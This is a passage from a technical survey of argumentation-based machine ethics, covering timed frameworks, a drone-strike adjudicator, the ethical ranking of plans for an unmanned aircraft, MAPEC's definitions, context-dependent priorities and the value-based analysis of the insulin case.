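The robot can also seek information itself. If it had asked the woman at 10:03 whether she was a nurse, it would have had G immediately. APEC can record her answer as an event, but none of its predicates gives the robot a reason to ask. An agent with a deadline needs such a reason, because otherwise it could treat the lack of an answer as evidence even though nobody had sought one.

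### Arguments that come and go

An argument can also stop applying without anyone refuting it. Suppose a real nurse reaches the visitor at 10:03, leaves at 10:05 to deal with an emergency, and comes back at 10:08. C is sound while she is there but does not apply while she is away. APEC would need a new counterargument at each change. Timed argumentation frameworks handle this case more directly by specifying the periods when each argument is available.

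In *Admissible sets of arguments in a timed context* (2010), Cobo, Martinez and Simari define a timed framework as a triple ⟨Args, Atts, Av⟩. Args and Atts are arguments and attacks, as in Dung's frameworks, and Av assigns each argument the set of time intervals during which it is available. An attack takes effect only while both arguments are available. Their earlier papers gave each argument a single interval, but the 2010 version allows interruptions. *Acceptability in Timed Frameworks with Intermittent Arguments* provides an algorithm for computing when an argument has a defence.

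An argument with several attackers is defended only while all of them are answered. In one of Cobo's worked examples, two arguments attack a third between times 10 and 20. One defender answers the first attacker from 12 to 20, and another answers the second from 10 to 15. Each attacker is answered at some point, but the third argument is defended only from 12 to 15, when both are answered. A list of attacks and replies without their times would not show this.

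In the corridor, let A, the argument for carrying on, be available throughout, and let B be available from 10:02 to 10:10, while the visitor is on the floor. C is available while the nurse is present, from 10:03 to 10:05 and from 10:08 to 10:10. So B is acceptable from 10:02 to 10:03 and from 10:05 to 10:08, and A is acceptable whenever the nurse is present. A robot that acted only on the currently acceptable argument would stop, drive off, turn round and drive off again.

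*Computational Complexity in Timed Argumentation Frameworks* (Mailly, Maris and Wallner, 2026) shows how to evaluate arguments over a period of time, not just at the current minute. It keeps Dung's definitions and builds an ordinary framework for each point in time from the arguments and attacks available then. An argument is possibly accepted over an interval if it is accepted at some point in it, and necessarily accepted if it is accepted at every point. In the paper's example, a traveller chooses between Vienna, Toulouse and the grandparents' farm. The farm is accepted in July, August and December, when hotels in Vienna and flights to Toulouse are both expensive, so over the whole year it is possibly but not necessarily accepted.

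This suits a robot whose actions take time. If the delivery lasts from 10:03 to 10:08, the robot can check whether A is accepted for all five minutes. A is not, because the nurse is away for nearly three of them, so the robot has a reason to stay even while she is there. The calculation is manageable because the framework changes only when an interval begins or ends. Mailly and colleagues show that most questions have the same computational complexity as in Dung's frameworks without time. They leave open how their results relate formally to those of Cobo's method, which builds time into the definition of a defence.

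Timed frameworks therefore do better than Terminates at determining what to accept now, which requires no knowledge of the future. The five-minute question does require it. Unlike the traveller, who has a calendar of prices, the robot has no schedule of emergencies. At 10:03 someone would have to forecast when the nurse will leave, and the accuracy of the answer would depend on that forecast.

An argument can also be called "available" either when its data are true or when people know about them. Hotels in Vienna are expensive in July whether or not the traveller has checked, so that argument is available when its data are true. In an example from Cobo and colleagues, the plan is to sail west from Spain to Asia. Starting in 1492, the objection that a large mass of land lies in the way attacks the plan, and the reply that a strait connects the two oceans becomes available in 1520. The land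 and the strait existed long before those dates, so these arguments become available when Europeans learn about them.

The two meanings of "available" give opposite results for the woman in the blue tunic. If availability depends on truth, C was never available, because no nurse was there. If it depends on what the robot had reason to believe, C was available from 10:03 and was answered at 10:05. A designer needs the belief-based meaning to judge whether the robot behaved reasonably, and the truth-based one to find out whether the visitor got help.

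### Deciding on conflicting reports

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, start with an adjudicator, an artificial agent that receives incompatible reports from other agents and has to recommend a course of action. In their scenario, a NATO squad has intelligence that terrorists are using an old hospital building to prepare an attack on civilians, but there may also be civilians inside. The squad wants to know whether it may destroy the building, so it sends drones and a soldier with wall-penetrating radar to find out who is there.

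The adjudicator applies the doctrine of double effect, a principle from the tradition of just war for acts with both good and bad effects. An act satisfies it when five clauses hold: the act is not forbidden in itself, its net benefit exceeds some threshold, the agent intends only the good effects, the agent does not intend the bad ones, and the bad effects are not the means to the good. Bringsjord and colleagues treat four of these as settled and leave only the clause about net benefit to the reports. They state it with fluents in the sense of the event calculus:

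Σ (from y = t+1 to H) [ Σ μ(f, y) for f initiated − Σ μ(f, y) for f terminated ] > γ

Here μ(f, y) is the utility of a fluent f at time y, and the inner sums cover the fluents that the act would initiate and terminate. γ is the threshold, and H is the horizon beyond which consequences no longer count. In the scenario, the clause holds if people inside are planning an attack and no civilians are present, and fails otherwise.

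The adjudicator grades its belief in a proposition on four levels, according to what it believes about the other agents. An agent withholds when it believes neither the proposition nor its negation.

- Level 1: at least one other agent believes the proposition.
- Level 2: in addition, believing it is more reasonable than withholding.
- Level 3: in addition, believing it is more reasonable than believing its negation.
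- Level 4: every agent believes it.

Informally, one attitude is more reasonable than another when more agents hold it. The next table lists the reports and the adjudicator's level of belief that the net-benefit clause fails. The last column applies the informal rule strictly, so a tie is not enough.

| Time | Newest report | Attitude of the reporting agent | Published level | Level by strict count |
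|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | The high-altitude drone detects nobody inside | Clause fails | 3 | 3 |
| t₂ | The low-altitude drone has a bug, and detects a person who is both inside and not inside | Withholds | 2 | 1 |
| t₃ | The radar detects two people by a desk, apparently assembling a weapon | Clause holds | 1 | 1 |
| t₄ | The low-altitude drone, now repaired, sees through a window that the men are civilians and the "weapon" is a car engine | Clause fails | 3 | 3 |

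The adjudicator ends with a level 3 belief that the clause fails, and concludes that the squad may not destroy the building. The published level at t₂ is hard to explain. The agents are tied, since one believes that the clause fails and one withholds. If a tie doesn't meet the requirement for level 2, the level is 1. If it does, the belief also meets the requirement for level 3, since nobody yet believes that the clause holds.

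The formal definition of reasonableness does not quite match the informal one either. It requires an agent on one side for every agent on the other, but the same agent can be counted each time. One radar operator would therefore balance any number of drones, and the belief could not reach level 3 at t₄ if a tie is not enough for that level.

Bringsjord and colleagues implemented part of the reasoning in ShadowProver, an automated theorem prover, which took between 2.87 and 3.82 seconds for each report. That is fast enough for this scenario, but their logic includes first-order logic, and no procedure can always detect when a first-order statement has no proof. A prover that has run for a minute may be close to a proof or may never find one. The agent using it is then in the same position as the robot at 10:04, so it needs a deadline for its own reasoning as well as for other people's replies.

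The scenario is harder if the squad has to decide at t₃. By the strict count, the belief that the clause holds and the belief that it fails are both at level 1. Bringsjord and colleagues set no level that a clause must reach before the squad may act, but the doctrine of double effect provides a default. It permits an act only if every clause holds, so the adjudicator cannot approve the strike unless it can establish the clause about net benefit.

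A similar default would help in the corridor. If the robot may leave an injured person only when it has established that someone qualified is attending, it stays at 10:03 without needing to predict whether anyone will answer C. It would also stay for a while beside a real nurse, which is a minor drawback. A default of this kind is harder to defend when doing nothing is dangerous. If the men really had been terrorists about to leave with a bomb, an adjudicator that waited for certainty could have let many people die.

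There is also a problem with how the adjudicator reaches level 3 at t₄. It counts the high-altitude drone and the repaired drone on the same side, but the high-altitude drone detected nobody and the repaired drone saw two men. Either the high-altitude drone missed them or they came in after its scan, so its report is either wrong or out of date and should not count at t₄. Without that report, one agent believes that the clause fails and one believes that it holds, and the level drops to 2.

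Bringsjord and colleagues come close to addressing this issue when they discuss Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. As they roughly state it, no procedure that satisfies certain axioms can turn individuals' preferences into group preferences unless one individual dictates the result. They reply that their agents send propositions backed by arguments, while Arrow's express only preferences, and that the adjudicator weighs the strength of those arguments. But the levels depend on how many agents believe something, and would be the same if the agents had given no reasons.

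Weighing the arguments gives a better result at t₄. The view through the window shows that the supposed weapon is a car engine, which undermines the radar report. Once the report is defeated, the clause fails, and the squad has a reason it can check.

At t₃, however, the same method is more dangerous than counting. The radar detected two people where the high-altitude drone detected none, so its report defeats the drone's. The faulty drone has contributed only a contradiction, which leaves the radar report as the only argument standing. The clause therefore holds, and the squad may destroy a building with two civilians in it. Counting would have left the matter undecided, so the default would have applied and the civilians would have been saved.

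The radar report prevails at t₃ only because nobody has yet looked through the window. If an act can't be undone, a designer could therefore require the agent to search for counterarguments before acting on the latest argument. The squad would have to send the repaired drone to the window before deciding, and the robot would have to ask the woman in the tunic whether she is a nurse.

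## Ranking plans by the rules they break: an unmanned aircraft

An agent can look for counterarguments, ask its questions and still find that every available action breaks some principle. It then needs an ethical policy, which is a set of ethical rules ranked by how bad they are to break. Almpani and colleagues took most of MAPEC's policy from an agent for unmanned aircraft that Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster described in 2013 and 2016.

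### When the ordinary plans run out

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes an agent that makes high-level decisions, such as which route to take, and leaves the flying to conventional control software. Programmers give the agent a library of plans, and it selects among them according to its goals and its beliefs, the term computer scientists use for its stored information about the situation. Dennis and colleagues assume that these plans are ethical by default and that someone has already verified them against the Rules of the Air, the regulations that pilots follow.

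In normal flight, the agent does no ethical reasoning. It starts only when no plan applies or when a plan it has tried isn't working. The agent then sends its goal and the relevant ethical concerns to a separate planner, which returns new plans, each labelled with the concerns it might breach. The agent doesn't send its ranking of those concerns, because its designers preferred not to reveal this policy to the planner.

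In one scenario, an unknown aircraft approaches head on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, so the agent turns right, but the intruder keeps coming and the library contains only another right turn. The planner suggests three alternatives: turning left, which breaks the right-turn rule; returning to base, which risks a collision with an aircraft; or making an emergency landing, which adds risks on the ground. The agent turns left. When the intruder matches that turn too, the agent returns to base, which works.

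The aircraft starts reasoning about ethics only when a plan fails, but a situation can be morally urgent without making any plan fail. When the delivery robot finds the visitor on the corridor floor at 10:02, its current plan still works. A robot built like the aircraft would drive past without reasoning about ethics, unless its designer had also made a person on the floor a trigger.

### Comparing two plans

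"Do not harm people" is too general for labelling plans, because moving ten metres to the left may endanger someone while the aircraft is on the ground but is often harmless in the air. Dennis and colleagues therefore write each concern as E(c, φ, i), where c is the context, such as taxiing or landing, φ is an observable outcome that would breach the concern in that context, and i is its rank, with higher ranks for worse breaches.

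Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a talk from 2021, puts the comparison of plans in three rules:

- A plan that breaches nothing is better than one that breaches something.
- Otherwise, set aside the concerns that both plans breach. The better plan is the one whose worst remaining breach is less serious.
- If the worst remaining breaches are equally serious, the plan with fewer breaches is better.

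The next table simplifies another of the 2013 scenarios, in which the aircraft is low on fuel and has no safe place to land.

| Plan | People (rank 3) | Infrastructure (rank 2) | Own aircraft (rank 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field with people in it | Breach | | |
| Field with power lines | | Breach | Breach |
| Empty public road | | Breach | |

Landing on the road and landing in the field with power lines involve the same rank 2 breach, so the agent ignores it when comparing them. Only the power-line plan has another breach, so the road is better. The plans for the two fields have no breach in common. Landing in the field with people involves a rank 3 breach, which is worse than rank 2, so the field with power lines is better even though that plan has two breaches rather than one. The agent therefore lands on the road. It makes the same choice in the full scenario, where every plan also breaks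 a rule against flying below 500 feet, because a breach shared by all three plans does not affect their ranking.

### Whether small breaches should add up

The plans are ranked lexicographically, like words in a dictionary, where the first letter that differs decides the order. Twenty more breaches of rank 1 or 2 would therefore not make the plan involving the power lines worse than the one involving the people.

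One good argument for this ranking is that no amount of property damage can justify steering at a person, so designers don't have to decide how much property a life is worth. Another is that they don't have to list exceptions. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) uses a similar order in a short program that gives protection of life a priority of 100, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. If an attacker asks where someone is, the program selects a lie, since the truth would endanger a life. It does this without an explicit exception for lies that save lives, and the output still records the lie as a breach of truthfulness. If two actions breach the same number of rules at every level, the program reports that the policy does not determine which to choose.

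The objections concern what the labels leave out. Dennis and colleagues label a plan with every concern it risks breaching, but not with how likely or how serious the breach would be. A remote chance of hitting a walker therefore counts for as much as near certainty, and for more than the certain loss of a power line that supplies a hospital. "Do not collide with people" is a single concern, so a plan that endangers one person in a field gets the same label as a plan that endangers fifty. The number of breaches also depends on how finely the designer divides the list of concerns. A plan that hits lights, signs and a fence breaches one concern if they are listed together as "property" and three if they are listed separately, though the damage is the same.

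A designer can partly address this by grading the concerns. A serious risk of killing someone could rank above destroying infrastructure, which could rank above a remote risk of injuring someone. Where to draw each boundary is a moral decision, and two plans just either side of it are treated very differently. Without such boundaries, the ranking can defeat its own purpose, because almost any emergency landing carries some small risk to people. If the planner labelled all of these risks, every plan would share the gravest breach, the agent would disregard that breach when comparing them, and damage to property would decide where to land. Numerical weights would let small harms add up, but someone would have to decide how much each harm counts relative to the others. Drechsler and Plump also think a total order may be too rigid, and mention thresholds and context-dependent priorities as possible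 remedies.

Their program also lets designers mark a rule as hard, and it compares hard rules before priorities. Designers should use this feature with care, because marking a rule as hard places it above the protection of life, whatever priority the table gives it. In their example, the hard rule is non-discrimination, so an action that endangers a life without discriminating would beat one that discriminates but endangers nobody.

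### What model checking established

Model checking explores every possible run of a program, or of a model of it, and tests whether a stated property holds in all of them. Dennis and colleagues applied it to the scenario with the intruder. They let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, and let each plan succeed or fail. One of the four properties they verified was:

□(B concern(φ₃) → B others-violate(φ₃, φ₄))

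Here □ means "always in the future" and B means "the agent believes". φ₃ is a collision with objects on the ground, and φ₄ is a collision with an aircraft. The formula means that if the chosen plan breaches φ₃, every untried plan breaches φ₃ or φ₄. Verifying each property took between 21 and 25 seconds and involved 54 states.

These properties do not guarantee that the agent always picks the best plan. Suppose that, after turning left had failed, the agent had chosen the emergency landing, which risks flying too low, hitting objects on the ground and colliding with an aircraft. The one untried plan would have been returning to base, which risks only a collision with an aircraft and is clearly better. All four properties would still have held, because the untried plan also breaches φ₄. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent picks the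 most ethical option.

*Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (Dennis and Slavkovik, 2018) describes a later test that replaced the planner with a random component, so that the model checker covered every combination of labels. The agent selected a plan only if all the others carried a more serious label. In another test, the designers used a fixed set of plans and varied which were available. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) reports that the aircraft would land on a public road only if it had no empty field to land in.

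All of this concerns how the agent chooses between plans once they have been labelled. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) prove only that the agent executes the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner labels a field as empty when people are lying in the long grass, the aircraft may land on them and the proof will still be correct. The 2013 prototype could not test this risk, because its planners were hard-coded for each scenario. Results from a related robot, which had to rescue people from hazards, suggest caution about formal models. Dennis and Slavkovik report that its chances of success in a model set on a five-by-five grid differed greatly from those in experiments, largely because the two environments differed.

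The people who write the rules can also make mistakes without noticing. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that had to get people out of a fire at night. Its designers used the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. They gave people's safety a value of +10 and lit lamps a value of −1, because lamps use electricity. People needed the lamps to see their way out, so lighting them counted as a bad means to a good end, and the system ruled out the evacuation. Dennis and Fisher doubt that the people whose values such a system represents would have noticed the problem when signing it off. Checking that the house evacuates people in every fire, by day and by night, would reveal the error without anyone having to follow the logic.

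### The same order in MAPEC

Definition 2 of MAPEC gives the policy as P = ⟨R, ≥⟩, where R is a set of ethical rules and ≥ ranks ethical events, which are MAPEC's arguments for principles. Definition 4 collects the events of each scenario in a set V and picks out the top ones:

Higher(V) = {e ∈ V : e ≥ eₙ for every eₙ ∈ V}

Scenario Lᵢ then ranks above Lⱼ if at least one of three conditions holds. Vⱼ∖Vᵢ stands for the events in Vⱼ that are not in Vᵢ.

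1. Vᵢ is empty and Vⱼ is not.
2. e₁ ≥ e₂ for every e₁ in Higher(Vⱼ∖Vᵢ) and every e₂ in Higher(Vᵢ∖Vⱼ).
3. e₁ = e₂ for all such pairs, and Higher(Vⱼ∖Vᵢ) has fewer members than Higher(Vᵢ∖Vⱼ).

These conditions follow the aircraft's three rules, but they do not fit Almpani and colleagues' published definition of V as the events that support a principle. In the corridor, stopping for the visitor supports the principle of helping, so its V has a member, while the V for driving past is empty. Under condition 1, driving past is therefore the more ethical scenario. The condition makes sense only if V lists violations, as the aircraft's sets do. Condition 3 has the opposite problem, since it favours the scenario with more top events, which would be wrong if V listed violations but is right if it lists supporting events.

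The direction of ≥ is also a problem. Almpani and colleagues read e₁ ≥ e₂ as "violating e₁ is equally or less unethical" than violating e₂, so Higher picks out the events that matter least. They also include an event e₀ that nobody can violate, and write e > e₀ for every other e. By their reading of the symbol, this means that breaking any real principle is less unethical than breaking e₀, but they state the opposite in words. Dennis and Fisher, who repeat the definition of a policy from the 2016 work, read ≥ in the same way but put the empty principle on the other side, Eφ₀ > Eφ, which is consistent. Almpani and colleagues probably made the mistake when adapting the definition.

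The 2013 paper numbers the concerns in one direction in its text and in the opposite direction in its code for an unmanned aircraft whose brakes fail on the runway. A reader who applied the rule in the text to the numbers in the code would wrongly send the aircraft straight on towards a manned one.

MAPEC's definition works after a few changes. V should list violations, and e₁ ≥ e₂ should mean that e₁ is at least as grave to violate as e₂. Condition 2 needs the strict sign >, since otherwise two equally bad scenarios would each rank above the other. Condition 3 needs the two sides of its count swapped. Finally, Higher should return e₀, which is otherwise unused, for an empty set. In the aircraft example, the road has no breach left after the shared one is set aside, so the comparison is between e₀ and damage to the aircraft, and the road ranks higher. Without this change, condition 2 would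 hold in both directions, because a statement about every member of an empty set is automatically true.

Even then, the scenarios do not form the complete order that Almpani and colleagues expect. A fourth plan that breaches only a concern about parked vehicles, also of rank 2, would tie with the road, since each has one top breach. It would also tie with the power lines, because condition 3 does not count their extra breach of rank 1. Yet the road is better than the power lines. Drechsler and Plump's method is the better one to adopt because it avoids this problem by counting breaches at every level from the top down until the counts differ, so the fourth plan beats the power lines at rank 1.

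MAPEC also ranks arguments, whereas the aircraft ranks principles. The duty to stop for the visitor may rest on two arguments, one from a general obligation to help and one from the hospital's policy on falls. If V contains both, driving past counts as two violations, and a duty supported by several arguments weighs more than an equally serious duty supported by only one. Ranking principles avoids this because each principle is counted once.

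### Priorities that depend on context

The aircraft has a separate ranking for each phase of flight and can be in only one phase at a time. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping contexts would be harder to handle. If one context's ranking covers φ₁ and φ₂, and another's covers φ₁ and φ₃, the agent has no way to compare φ₂ with φ₃.

To handle contexts, Almpani and colleagues use a scheme that Antonis Kakas and Pavlos Moraitis developed for autonomous agents in 2003. It treats priorities as rules that can conflict. Object-level rules recommend actions, first-level rules rank the object-level rules, and higher-order rules rank the first-level rules. In an evacuation, for example, the hospital might use its delivery robot to take smoke hoods to patients who cannot leave their beds.

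| Level | Rule | Ordinary day on the ward | Evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | r₁: keep going if a delivery is due | Applies | Applies |
| Object | r₂: stop if someone is on the floor | Applies | Applies |
| First | p₁: r₂ has priority over r₁ | Applies | Applies |
| First | p₂: r₁ has priority over r₂ in an evacuation | Does not apply | Applies |
| Higher-order | c₁: p₂ has priority over p₁ | Nothing to settle | Applies |

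On an ordinary day, p₁ is the only priority in force, so the robot stops for the visitor. In an evacuation, p₁ and p₂ contradict each other and c₁ resolves the conflict in favour of p₂, so the robot keeps going. Without c₁, both actions would be defensible and the robot would be as undecided as it was between arguments A and B. The context is now part of the data, so people can dispute it. If a nurse points out that the alarm is only a drill, she undermines the datum that p₂ relies on, and p₁ again determines what the robot does.

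Almpani and colleagues describe these levels in words, but Definition 4 uses a single fixed order. A designer could combine the two by first working out which priorities hold in the current context and then ranking the scenarios by those priorities. This would handle overlapping contexts if someone had written a rule like c₁ for the overlap.

Gorgias, an existing inference engine, can run policies of this kind. It builds arguments from rules and priorities and can trace which ones led to a decision. *rAIson* (Moraitis, Spanoudakis and Kakas, 2026) presents a commercial platform that lets people write policies for Gorgias by answering questions in ordinary language. In its example, an agent negotiating a salary refuses an offer close to the expected salary by default, but accepts if planned rises would bring the pay well above expectations within two years. The platform turns this policy into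 code with the same three levels as the robot's rules.

Moraitis and colleagues, who all work for the company behind rAIson, report that the platform can handle several dozen options and several hundred decision rules. They list applications of Gorgias in gynaecological diagnosis, access to data and the investigation of cyber-attacks, as well as one by Almpani and others that classifies medical devices for regulators. The platform was still in beta testing in May 2026, and they do not measure how well its decisions turn out. They promise "absolute reliability" of the reasoning, but like the aircraft's proof, this assures only that the rules are applied correctly, so Gorgias would still apply p₂ if someone had written it the wrong way round.

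### Consent before examination

A ranking selects among finished plans, but an agent may also have to work out which steps its duties require and in what order. Dennis and Perea del Olmo ran into this problem when they programmed rules for medical consent in *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning* (2021). Their system has strict rules, defeasible rules and defeaters, which block a conclusion without establishing its opposite, as argument C does. They also added an operator for "ought", which MAPEC lacks.

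The main case is Mrs A., who is 88 and severely anaemic, possibly from stomach bleeding that would kill her if untreated. She refuses an examination. In the program, the danger to her life creates a duty to treat, and her refusal defeats that duty. Her anaemia casts doubt on her capacity to decide, which defeats the refusal and reinstates the duty. If she has refused in a living will, a document written in advance, this removes the doubt and her refusal stands.

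The program follows this chain correctly. If the patient has no living will, it recommends that the doctor obtain consent, examine and treat her, and consult her next of kin. If she has one, it recommends nothing. But the recommendations have no order, and they don't show that the doctor has to ask before examining the patient or that the duty to examine depends on the answer. Dennis and Perea del Olmo considered making consent a condition of the duty to examine, but that would have required a separate rule for requesting consent. It would also have removed the connection they wanted, in which the duty to examine is the reason the doctor has to ask.

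The program also cannot derive a duty to take the means to an end. For example, it cannot infer that a government ought to introduce vaccine passports from the premises that the government ought to enable travel and that the passports would enable it. Dennis and Perea del Olmo suggest that the logic should include the rule that if X leads to Y, and someone ought to bring about Y, then they ought to do X. This rule is too broad as stated. The delivery robot ought to get help for the visitor, and setting off the fire alarm would bring help, but it does not follow that the robot ought to set off the alarm. The robot has to compare that plan with others, such as calling a nurse.

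Other researchers evaluate whole plans for this reason. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2018), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, extend ethical principles from single actions to plans. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) ranks plans by values in levels of priority, and writes the values in a logic of time, so that a value can concern the order of events. Drechsler and Plump propose similar formulas for properties such as authorisation, and theirs adapts easily to Mrs A.:

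always (examine → consented)

A plan to examine her first and ask afterwards breaches this property, but a plan to ask first and examine her only if she agrees does not.

But once the property is part of a ranking, the outcome depends on its position. In Drechsler and Plump's illustrative table, protection of life has priority 100 and respect for autonomy 70. If leaving Mrs A. untreated counts as endangering her life, the program will prefer to treat her against her living will. The defeasible rules avoid this because her refusal cancels the duty to treat, so there is no breach to rank. Ranking autonomy above life would uphold the living will, but also a refusal she made while anaemia had clouded her judgement, unless the test for a breach of autonomy took her capacity into account. That test would then have to contain the reasoning about anaemia and living wills that the defeasible rules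 state explicitly.

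## Breaking a rule for a good reason: the insulin case

Mrs A.'s doctor has to weigh a danger to her life against her own refusal. In a well-known problem from legal philosophy, the person in danger and the person with the right to refuse are different people. Hal and Carla both have diabetes. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without it. Carla keeps some at home, but Hal has no permission to enter her house. If he breaks in and takes it, he will save his own life but may endanger hers.

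Jules Coleman argued that Hal may take the insulin but should compensate Carla. George Christie replied that Hal would be justified even if he were too poor to pay, since nobody should die because of poverty. Christie concluded that Hal cannot owe compensation even when he has the money. This doesn't follow, because poverty could excuse Hal from a debt he would otherwise owe.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, turn the dispute into a model for software agents. They follow the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that serious moral decisions begin with the details of a situation and that principles emerge from them. Their agent therefore evaluates how each action would affect the things people value, instead of following a list of rules as the aircraft does.

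### Four situations

The model describes each person by whether they have insulin, have money and are alive. Anyone with insulin survives, so only six of the eight combinations are possible, and two people have 36 joint states. The story can start in four of these states, which differ in who has money.

| Start | Who has money | If Hal does nothing | If Hal takes the insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | Neither | Hal dies | Carla dies |
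| q₁ | Carla | Hal dies | Carla lives if she buys more |
| q₂ | Hal | Hal dies | Carla lives if Hal compensates her |
| q₃ | Both | Hal dies | Carla lives if either of them pays |

A joint action combines what Hal and Carla each do and leads from one state to the next. In j₀ neither does anything, in j₁ Hal takes the insulin, in j₂ Carla buys more, and in j₃ Hal compensates her. The function τ gives the resulting state. For example, τ(q₂, j₁) = q₈ and τ(q₈, j₃) = q₁₄. In q₁₄ both are alive and have insulin, but neither has money. τ(q₂, j₃) is undefined because Hal cannot compensate Carla for something he has not yet taken.

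Two values matter, life and freedom. Freedom here means the ability to act, which a person loses when their money runs out. Each value belongs to someone, so L(Hal) is Hal's life and F(Carla) is Carla's freedom.

### From a scheme to attacks

The agent builds its arguments from a scheme that Atkinson and Bench-Capon adapted from the philosopher Douglas Walton. *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2007) gives the formal version, where π(q) is the set of facts true in state q, and δ records whether a step promotes (+) or demotes (−) a value.

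| Scheme | Hal's argument A1 | Formal version |
|---|---|---|
| In the current circumstances R | Hal has no insulin | The current state is q |
| we should perform action A | Hal should take Carla's | The agent should do its part in j |
| which will result in new circumstances S | Hal has insulin | τ(q, j) = q′ |
| which will realise goal G | Hal does not die | p ∈ π(q′) and p ∉ π(q) |
| which will promote value V | Hal's life | δ(q, q′, v) = + |

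Hal is already alive, so strictly speaking, A1 uses a negative form of the scheme, in which the agent acts to avoid demoting a value.

The scheme separates the result, the goal and the value because people can object to each. *Computational Representation of Practical Argument* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2006) gives the example of someone who plans to take a train to London to see a friend before the friend moves to Australia. If the point is to be in London (the result), the traveller could drive instead. If it is to see the friend (the goal), they could meet at Heathrow. If it is friendship (the value), a phone call and an apology may be enough.

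The scheme has sixteen critical questions. Some concern whether the agent has described the problem properly, for instance whether the action is possible or the value legitimate. One is about whether the circumstances are as stated. Others concern the choice itself, such as whether another action would promote the same value or whether this one has a bad side effect. An unfavourable answer becomes an attack. The full model has thirteen arguments. The next table shows six of the twelve that follow A1, each with a critical question that fits it.

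| Argument | Attacks | Critical question |
|---|---|---|
| A2: Carla has no money, so Hal should leave the insulin or she will die | A1 | Does the action have a side effect that demotes another value? |
| A3: Hal should take it and compensate Carla | A2, A5 | Is there another way to promote the value? |
| A4: Carla does have money | A2 | Are the circumstances as described? |
| A5: Hal should take it and Carla should buy more | A2, A3 | Is there another way to promote the value? |
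| A8: Hal has no money to compensate her with | A3 | Is the action possible? |
| A12: Hal should take it and keep his money | A3 | Does the action have a side effect that demotes another value? |

Atkinson and Bench-Capon list A5 as the target of A12. But A5 already lets Hal keep his money, and their later calculation works only if A12 attacks A3.

In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Legal case-based reasoning as practical reasoning*, an agent can question a circumstance that it could assume but cannot confirm, even if it doesn't know that the circumstance is false. The 2007 paper adds a seventeenth question, whether the other agent will do its part. This question can be raised against A5, since Carla dies if she doesn't buy more insulin.

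The formal scheme covers only the next state, which is not enough for A2. When Hal takes the insulin in q₀, the next state is q₄, where Carla is still alive. She dies one step later. In *Taking the Long View*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon extended the scheme to cover later consequences.

### Audiences

Atkinson and Bench-Capon use a value-based argumentation framework to decide which attacks succeed. Bench-Capon defines this framework in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* as ⟨AR, attacks, V, val, P⟩. AR and attacks are the arguments and attacks of Dung's frameworks, V is a set of values, val assigns each argument a value, and P is a set of audiences, each of which is an ordering of the values. The idea comes from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that the force of an argument depends on the people it addresses.

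X defeats Y for an audience if X attacks Y and the audience does not prefer val(Y) to val(X). An attack therefore succeeds when the two values are equal. Removing the failed attacks leaves an ordinary framework, to which Dung's definitions apply. Statements of fact have the value "truth", which every audience ranks first, so no audience can reject a fact because it prefers another value.

Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, analyses a simpler version of the insulin case with only two values, life and property.

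| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| a: Hal may use another person's property to save his life | Life | d, f |
| b: Hal may take the insulin only if he compensates Carla by replacing it | Property | a, e |
| c: Nobody should die because they are too poor to pay | Life | b |
| d: Even starvation is no defence to theft | Property | c |
| e: Hal is endangering Carla's life | Life | a |
| f: Nobody may save their own life by endangering another's | Life | c |

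For an audience that puts life first, *b*'s attacks on *a* and *e* fail, and so does *d*'s attack on *c*. Nothing else attacks *e*, so the audience accepts *e*, which defeats *a*. That leaves *d* and *f* with no attackers. *f* then defeats *c*, the only attacker of *b*, so the audience accepts {*b*, *d*, *e*, *f*}.

For an audience that puts property first, the attacks from c on b and from a on d fail, so the audience accepts b and d. Since b defeats a and e, no remaining argument attacks f, and the accepted set is {b, d, f}. Both audiences accept b, so they agree that Hal may take the insulin only if he replaces it. Bench-Capon calls an argument "objectively acceptable" when every audience accepts it, however it ranks its values.

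The agreement depends on the danger to Carla. If she is a pharmacist without diabetes, argument e no longer applies. The audience that puts life first then accepts {a, c}, so Hal may take the insulin and owes nothing. The other audience still accepts {b, d, f}.

With a strict order of values, each audience gets exactly one preferred extension unless some arguments with the same value attack each other in a circle. Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain in *Value-based Argumentation* that any circle containing two or more values must include an argument with a lower value attacking one with a higher value. That attack fails, which breaks the circle.

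### Whose life and whose money

The larger model must also specify whose interests come first. Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that each person's life matters more than that person's freedom, and consider five rankings that Hal might adopt.

| Hal's order | Neither has money | Only Carla | Only Hal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial: L(Hal) = L(Carla) > F(Hal) = F(Carla) | Leaves it | Takes it | Takes it and pays | Takes it, may pay |
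| Self-interested: L(Hal) > L(Carla) > F(Hal) > F(Carla) | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it and pays | Takes it, keeps his money |
| Selfish: L(Hal) > F(Hal) > L(Carla) > F(Carla) | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it, keeps his money | Takes it, keeps his money |
| Noble: L(Carla) > L(Hal) > F(Carla) > F(Hal) | Leaves it | Takes it | Takes it and pays | Takes it and pays |
| Sacrificial: L(Carla) > F(Carla) > L(Hal) > F(Hal) | Leaves it | Leaves it | Takes it only if he pays | Takes it only if he pays |

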